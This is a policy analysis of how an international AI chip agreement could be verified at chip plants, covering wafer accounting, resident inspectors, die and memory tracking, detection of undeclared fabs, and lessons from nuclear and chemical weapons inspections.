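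Two other clauses would affect plants just as much. One restricts research that advances AI chip fabrication. Engineers constantly adjust a process to raise its yield, and inspectors would have to tell that work from a forbidden advance, much as US officials now have to tell maintenance from upgrades at Samsung's plant in Xi'an. The other lets machines for making AI chips move between member countries only if the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, agrees by consensus. ASML would then need permission from both Washington and Beijing to deliver a machine to TSMC. The Dutch government already objects to Washington alone having that kind of control.

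*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry that would track chips from production to the organisations using them, along with production caps and audits. It does not assume that the politics or the technology is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is more confident about the registry and rates it as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

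*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six include tracking chip production, but only three include inspecting plants. MIRI's draft isn't one of the three, presumably because it leaves the methods open. Several proposals would therefore rely on production figures without specifying who would check them at the plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would work today because so few companies make the chips, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They did not study the legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

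### From declaration to resident inspectors

None of these proposals describes a full inspection regime, but together they suggest a workable order of steps. Each government would first declare its plants and their machines, products and monthly capacity. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips, and Scher and colleagues say that probably only two or three plants run the TSMC processes behind most of them. The declared list would be considerably longer, particularly in China, because the draft also covers plants "potentially producing" AI chips, which would have to include 28 nm plants that could switch to 7 nm.

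On a baseline visit, inspectors would count the machines, compare them with the toolmakers' delivery records and look for links to other buildings. They could then check the declared capacity. If one immersion machine can support about 2,000 7 nm wafers a month, a plant that declares 10,000 needs five. An inspector who found seven would ask about the other two. They might be under repair or making older chips, but together they could process another 4,000 wafers a month.

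After that, inspectors have to stay at the plant. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Chip plants run day and night, and it takes about five people to fill one post around the clock. Two posts at each of 20 plants would need about 200 inspectors, not counting those who would visit packaging firms and memory makers. That is a lot compared with the 11 export control officers the United States had abroad in 2025, but the inspectors would cost little compared with the plants.

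Cameras would be most useful where wafers enter and leave. Inside the cleanroom, they would show the machines, which the owner wants to keep secret, but not the wafers in their closed carriers.

### The wafer balance

The inspectors' main tool would be a monthly account:

opening stock + blank wafers received − wafers shipped − wafers scrapped − closing stock = wafers unaccounted for

A plant's stock includes unfinished wafers. If a plant starts 10,000 wafers a month and each takes three months, about 30,000 are in progress at any time. Blank wafers come from a few suppliers, so inspectors can compare the plant's figures with the suppliers' deliveries. Test wafers are a weak point in this check. Plants use many of them to check machines and often reuse them, so staff could record a wafer as a test and make AI dies on it. Inspectors would need to see test and scrapped wafers as well as finished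 ones.

Suppose a plant declares 10,000 wafers a month and the inspectors cannot account for 1% of them. With 80 large dies on each wafer and a yield of 50%, the missing wafers hold

100 × 80 × 0.5 = 4,000 working AI dies a month.

Those 100 wafers weigh about 13 kg and fit into four standard carriers.

How much error governments could tolerate depends on what they want to prevent. The table shows how many wafers would have to go missing in a year to supply hidden computing sites of three sizes. It assumes that each working die is as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI processor when it came out in 2022.

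| Hidden site | Missing wafers needed | Share of this plant's yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, the draft's limit for unmonitored chips | Less than one | Practically zero |
| 10,000 H100s | 250 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 H100s | 2,500 | 2% |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most unhidden sites of 10,000 or more H100s, mainly by satellite. A 1% error in the wafer count would be far too large for a state trying to rule out a hidden site of that size. If 20 plants of this size contributed equally to such a site, each could lose only about one wafer a month before the state could no longer rule it out. No wafer count could enforce the 16-chip limit, since a single wafer holds 40 working dies. Enforcing it would depend on sales records, tips from staff and visits to buildings.

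Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China, tolerates more error. It would track 98.5% of chips, according to the summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million, and 1.5% of that is about 300,000. A secret project with that many chips could do a great deal, but would still have far less computing power than the monitored projects. An error of 1% may therefore be acceptable for stopping a cheater from getting ahead, but not for preventing any large hidden project.

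In principle, a wafer count can be exact, because makers commonly engrave a number on each wafer and the plant's software records where it goes. Inspectors can then ask about a specific missing wafer. A steady loss also becomes easier to detect over time, because honest counting errors partly cancel out. Random errors of about 100 wafers a month would typically add up to about 350 over a year, while a steady loss of 100 a month would add up to 1,200.

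Counting dies is harder. The plant's 10,000 wafers hold 800,000 dies. If the owner reports a yield of 50% but achieves 55%, it has 40,000 undeclared working dies a month, ten times as many as in the missing wafers, and the wafer account still balances. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check the test results and watch the plant destroy the rejected dies. The draft agreement already counts a broken finished chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. Extending that rule to bare dies would probably help more than reducing the wafer error from 1% to 0.2%.

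Inspectors can also compare a chip plant's records with those of memory makers. If each die needs four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, as in Huawei's 910C, a cheater who stole 4,000 dies a month would need 16,000 stacks a month to go with them. The cheater would have to falsify a memory maker's records as well, or design a processor that uses ordinary memory, as Huawei apparently has with one version of the Ascend 950.

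### Following the dies out of the plant

Wafer accounting shows how many wafers a plant processed, but the plant could still report AI dies as phone chips. A wafer holds about 80 large AI dies or about 640 phone-sized ones, so an optical gauge at the exit could check the grid on every wafer without recording the circuits. Inspectors could then compare a small sample of dies with the declared layout. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. But the memory isn't added until packaging, and a designer could split a processor into many small dies. Inspectors should therefore also control the masks, because a secret product would need dozens of its own.

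Once dies leave the plant, each holder would sign for them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) calls for a paper trail in which the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. This would give each company a reason to check the next one. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, because a data centre for training a leading model needs a large number of chips. MIRI's draft is stricter. Each member government must give the technical body 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and wait for its approval. It must also update its register of larger chip clusters at least every 90 days. If a packaging firm ships every day, its government would always have about two weeks of notices pending, so the technical body would in practice have to approve shipping schedules.

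Chips are easy to lose at this stage. According to a report on smuggling reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), 609 H100s fit into one small freight box. One month's 4,000 dies, finished as H100s, would fit in seven. Epoch AI bases its estimates of chips diverted to China mainly on public indictments and journalism, which cover only the cases that came to light. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies once tracked sensitive chips by having employees watch the production run and accompany the chips to their destination. That would be unworkable for millions of processors. Scher and Thiergart prefer giving each chip a secret key or a physical fingerprint to relying on serial numbers, which a determined state can fake. They estimate that this would take one to three years.

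Inspectors would also need challenge visits, which are short-notice visits to undeclared sites. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council approves these visits, and it takes its active decisions by consensus. If that rule applies to challenge visits, the United States and China could each veto visits to its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The chip agreement would need a similar rule.

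### Looking for undeclared plants

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can make leading AI chips in a secret plant today, because the plant would be too large and complex to hide. They expect this to remain true for some years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching for new construction and restricting chipmaking machines and silicon wafers. Several signs could reveal a secret plant, though some are weak evidence on their own.

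| Sign | How it helps | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Few companies make them, and each machine needs parts and service | Many plants for older chips already have immersion machines |
| Power | A large plant draws a high, steady load | So do data centres, smelters and paper mills |
| Ultrapure water | A plant needs a large treatment works | Display factories need one too, and recycling reduces the intake |
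| Gases and chemicals | Plants need regular deliveries at unusual purity | Makers of older chips, displays and solar cells buy many of the same ones |
| Specialist staff | Running a process takes years of experience | Engineers often change jobs, and a state can hide where they work |

Power and water use are weak evidence that a site is a chip plant. If each 7 nm wafer takes 1,500 kilowatt-hours, a plant making 10,000 a month draws roughly 20 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres use more than 10 megawatts, and many factories do too. At eight cubic metres of water per wafer, the plant would use about an Olympic swimming pool of water a day, which a city's water company would notice but satellites might not detect. Power data are better for checking that a declared plant has shut down, a use that Ansari reports from earlier work.

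The best sign of a secret chip plant is its machines. According to the report on The Republic of Agora, an extreme ultraviolet machine costs $350 million and travels in 13 truck-sized containers and 250 crates. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* explains that an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, so the rest of the production line is also hard to hide. Even a secret plant making 100 wafers a month would need almost all of these machines. Stealing 100 wafers from a declared plant would be far cheaper, so inspectors have good reason to spend most of their time at declared plants.

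Koopmanschap and Barten's argument is weaker for 7 nm chips, which SMIC makes without extreme ultraviolet machines. A cheating government could build a 7 nm plant in plain sight, as companies with reported links to Huawei did in Shenzhen, and declare that it makes 28 nm chips for cars, so it would probably not hide the plant in a mountain. The treaty would then depend on inspectors getting inside the plant.

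Analysts usually have time to detect an undeclared plant during construction. The plant in Singapore took 22 months to reach its first sample lot. If an undeclared plant took as long, monthly satellite images would give analysts about 20 chances to notice it before it made anything. A government could save much of that time by putting machines into an existing cleanroom, so the first declaration should include empty cleanrooms and buildings such as the abandoned plant in Chengdu.

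Even perfect plant inspections would miss chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners. They think roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further work, and that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Additional research for Plan A* also describes substantial uncertainty about secret projects, and disagreement within the scenario's team. The problem should shrink as existing chips wear out or become obsolete, provided that inspectors keep new ones from replacing them.

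### Nuclear and chemical precedents

Nuclear inspectors already do much of the work that inspecting chip plants would involve. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare their nuclear material and its location, and inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the sites and keep them under surveillance. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. An agency for chip plants would have far fewer sites to monitor.

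Chips are also easier to account for than nuclear material in liquid or powder form, because the wafers in a carrier can be counted rather than estimated. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho would separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kg a year, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that the accounts of an older plant, at Tokai, were about 200 kg short after 25 years. Officials later attributed most of the gap to measurement errors and plutonium left in waste.

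| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Weight, often with measurement error | Numbered wafers and chips |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg of plutonium, a figure unchanged for decades | Thousands of chips, and fewer as AI methods improve |
| Traces | Radiation, and particles that inspectors can find years later | Almost none |
| Useful life | Decades or longer | A few years |

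Improvements in AI methods are the biggest problem for a chip treaty because they allow fewer chips to train an equally dangerous model. A margin of error that governments accept in the first year might be too large by the fifth, so inspectors would have to keep reducing it.

A chip inspector who could visit only one of two connected SMIC buildings could miss what SMIC made in the other, much as IAEA inspectors missed secret work in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre and found the declared material in order, while Iraq worked on a secret weapons programme partly in other buildings at the same site. States later gave the agency wider access through an additional protocol.

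Scher and colleagues also cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. The inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. At a chip plant, they would have to check every van and bag, because one carrier of 25 wafers can hold a thousand working AI dies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections of ordinary chemical companies, about 240 in a normal year, are a better model for chip plants than its inspections of weapons facilities. States have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and destroyed most of them, whereas chip plants would keep running. Chemical companies can cover equipment or limit what inspectors see, as long as they offer another way to show that they are complying. In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a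 challenge inspection of another state, perhaps because each feared damage to diplomatic relations or an inspection in return. Routine inspections of chip plants therefore need to be strong enough to work without challenge inspections.

### Secrets, military chips and political will

Chipmakers would reasonably object that inspectors could steal their trade secrets. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists inspections among the ways to acquire technical knowledge about chipmaking. It also says that running a plant requires know-how that takes years to gain, so an inspector at the gate would learn much less than an engineer hired away from the plant already knows. Gauges that report only the number of dies on a wafer would keep the circuit designs secret.

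Yield, which companies guard closely, is harder to protect because inspectors need to know how many dies work, and anyone who also knows the number of wafers can calculate it. The technical body could hold the figures and tell governments only whether the account balances, but rival companies would still have to trust its staff.

A government might also use inspections to spy or plan sabotage. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could leak sensitive information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that all sides should vet monitoring devices and that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. It also proposes interviews, protected channels for whistleblowers, and national intelligence as separate checks. These checks need little new technology and would be useful at chip plants, where a production planner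 would probably know about a secret order. However, a state can threaten its own citizens to stop them from talking.

Military chips made on the same line are a bigger problem. If a government exempts 500 wafers a month from inspection, those wafers could hold 20,000 working AI dies, five times as many as in the 1% error. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons, so a treaty would do better to avoid rules that depend on what a military chip does. Inspectors could count the exempt wafers and use the gauge to confirm that the dies are small, without seeing the design. Many chips for radios and missiles would pass this check, but a large military AI processor would not. Governments would have to count such processors under the same limits as civilian ones or accept a known gap in verification.

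The hardest objection to answer is that governments lack the political will for an agreement, which better inspection methods can't create. Scher and colleagues concede that the will doesn't exist today and propose building up the agreement in stages. *An international AI slowdown is ready* argues that the technology is no reason to wait, since human auditors could already monitor AI companies closely. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that an agreement could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, chip plants and cloud computing. Those members would have to include Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and also China, which can now make AI chips at home. Taiwan's diplomatic status need not prevent inspections, since the IAEA has kept inspecting nuclear sites there even though Taiwan lost its membership in the agency in the early 1970s.

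Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies make nearly all advanced chips is ending, while some of the technology a treaty would need is still years away. American export controls may be shortening that period by giving China more reason to build its own plants and machines. The controls also make Chinese companies less willing to show anyone what they have built.

Governments could begin with a trial, without a treaty or AI chips. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes in which a team tries to defeat the checks. Two countries could each offer a plant that makes ordinary 28 nm chips and let the other's inspectors keep the wafer account for six months. The host would secretly remove 20 wafers a month, about the amount that matters for a hidden site of 10,000 H100s, and the inspectors would try to find out when and how.
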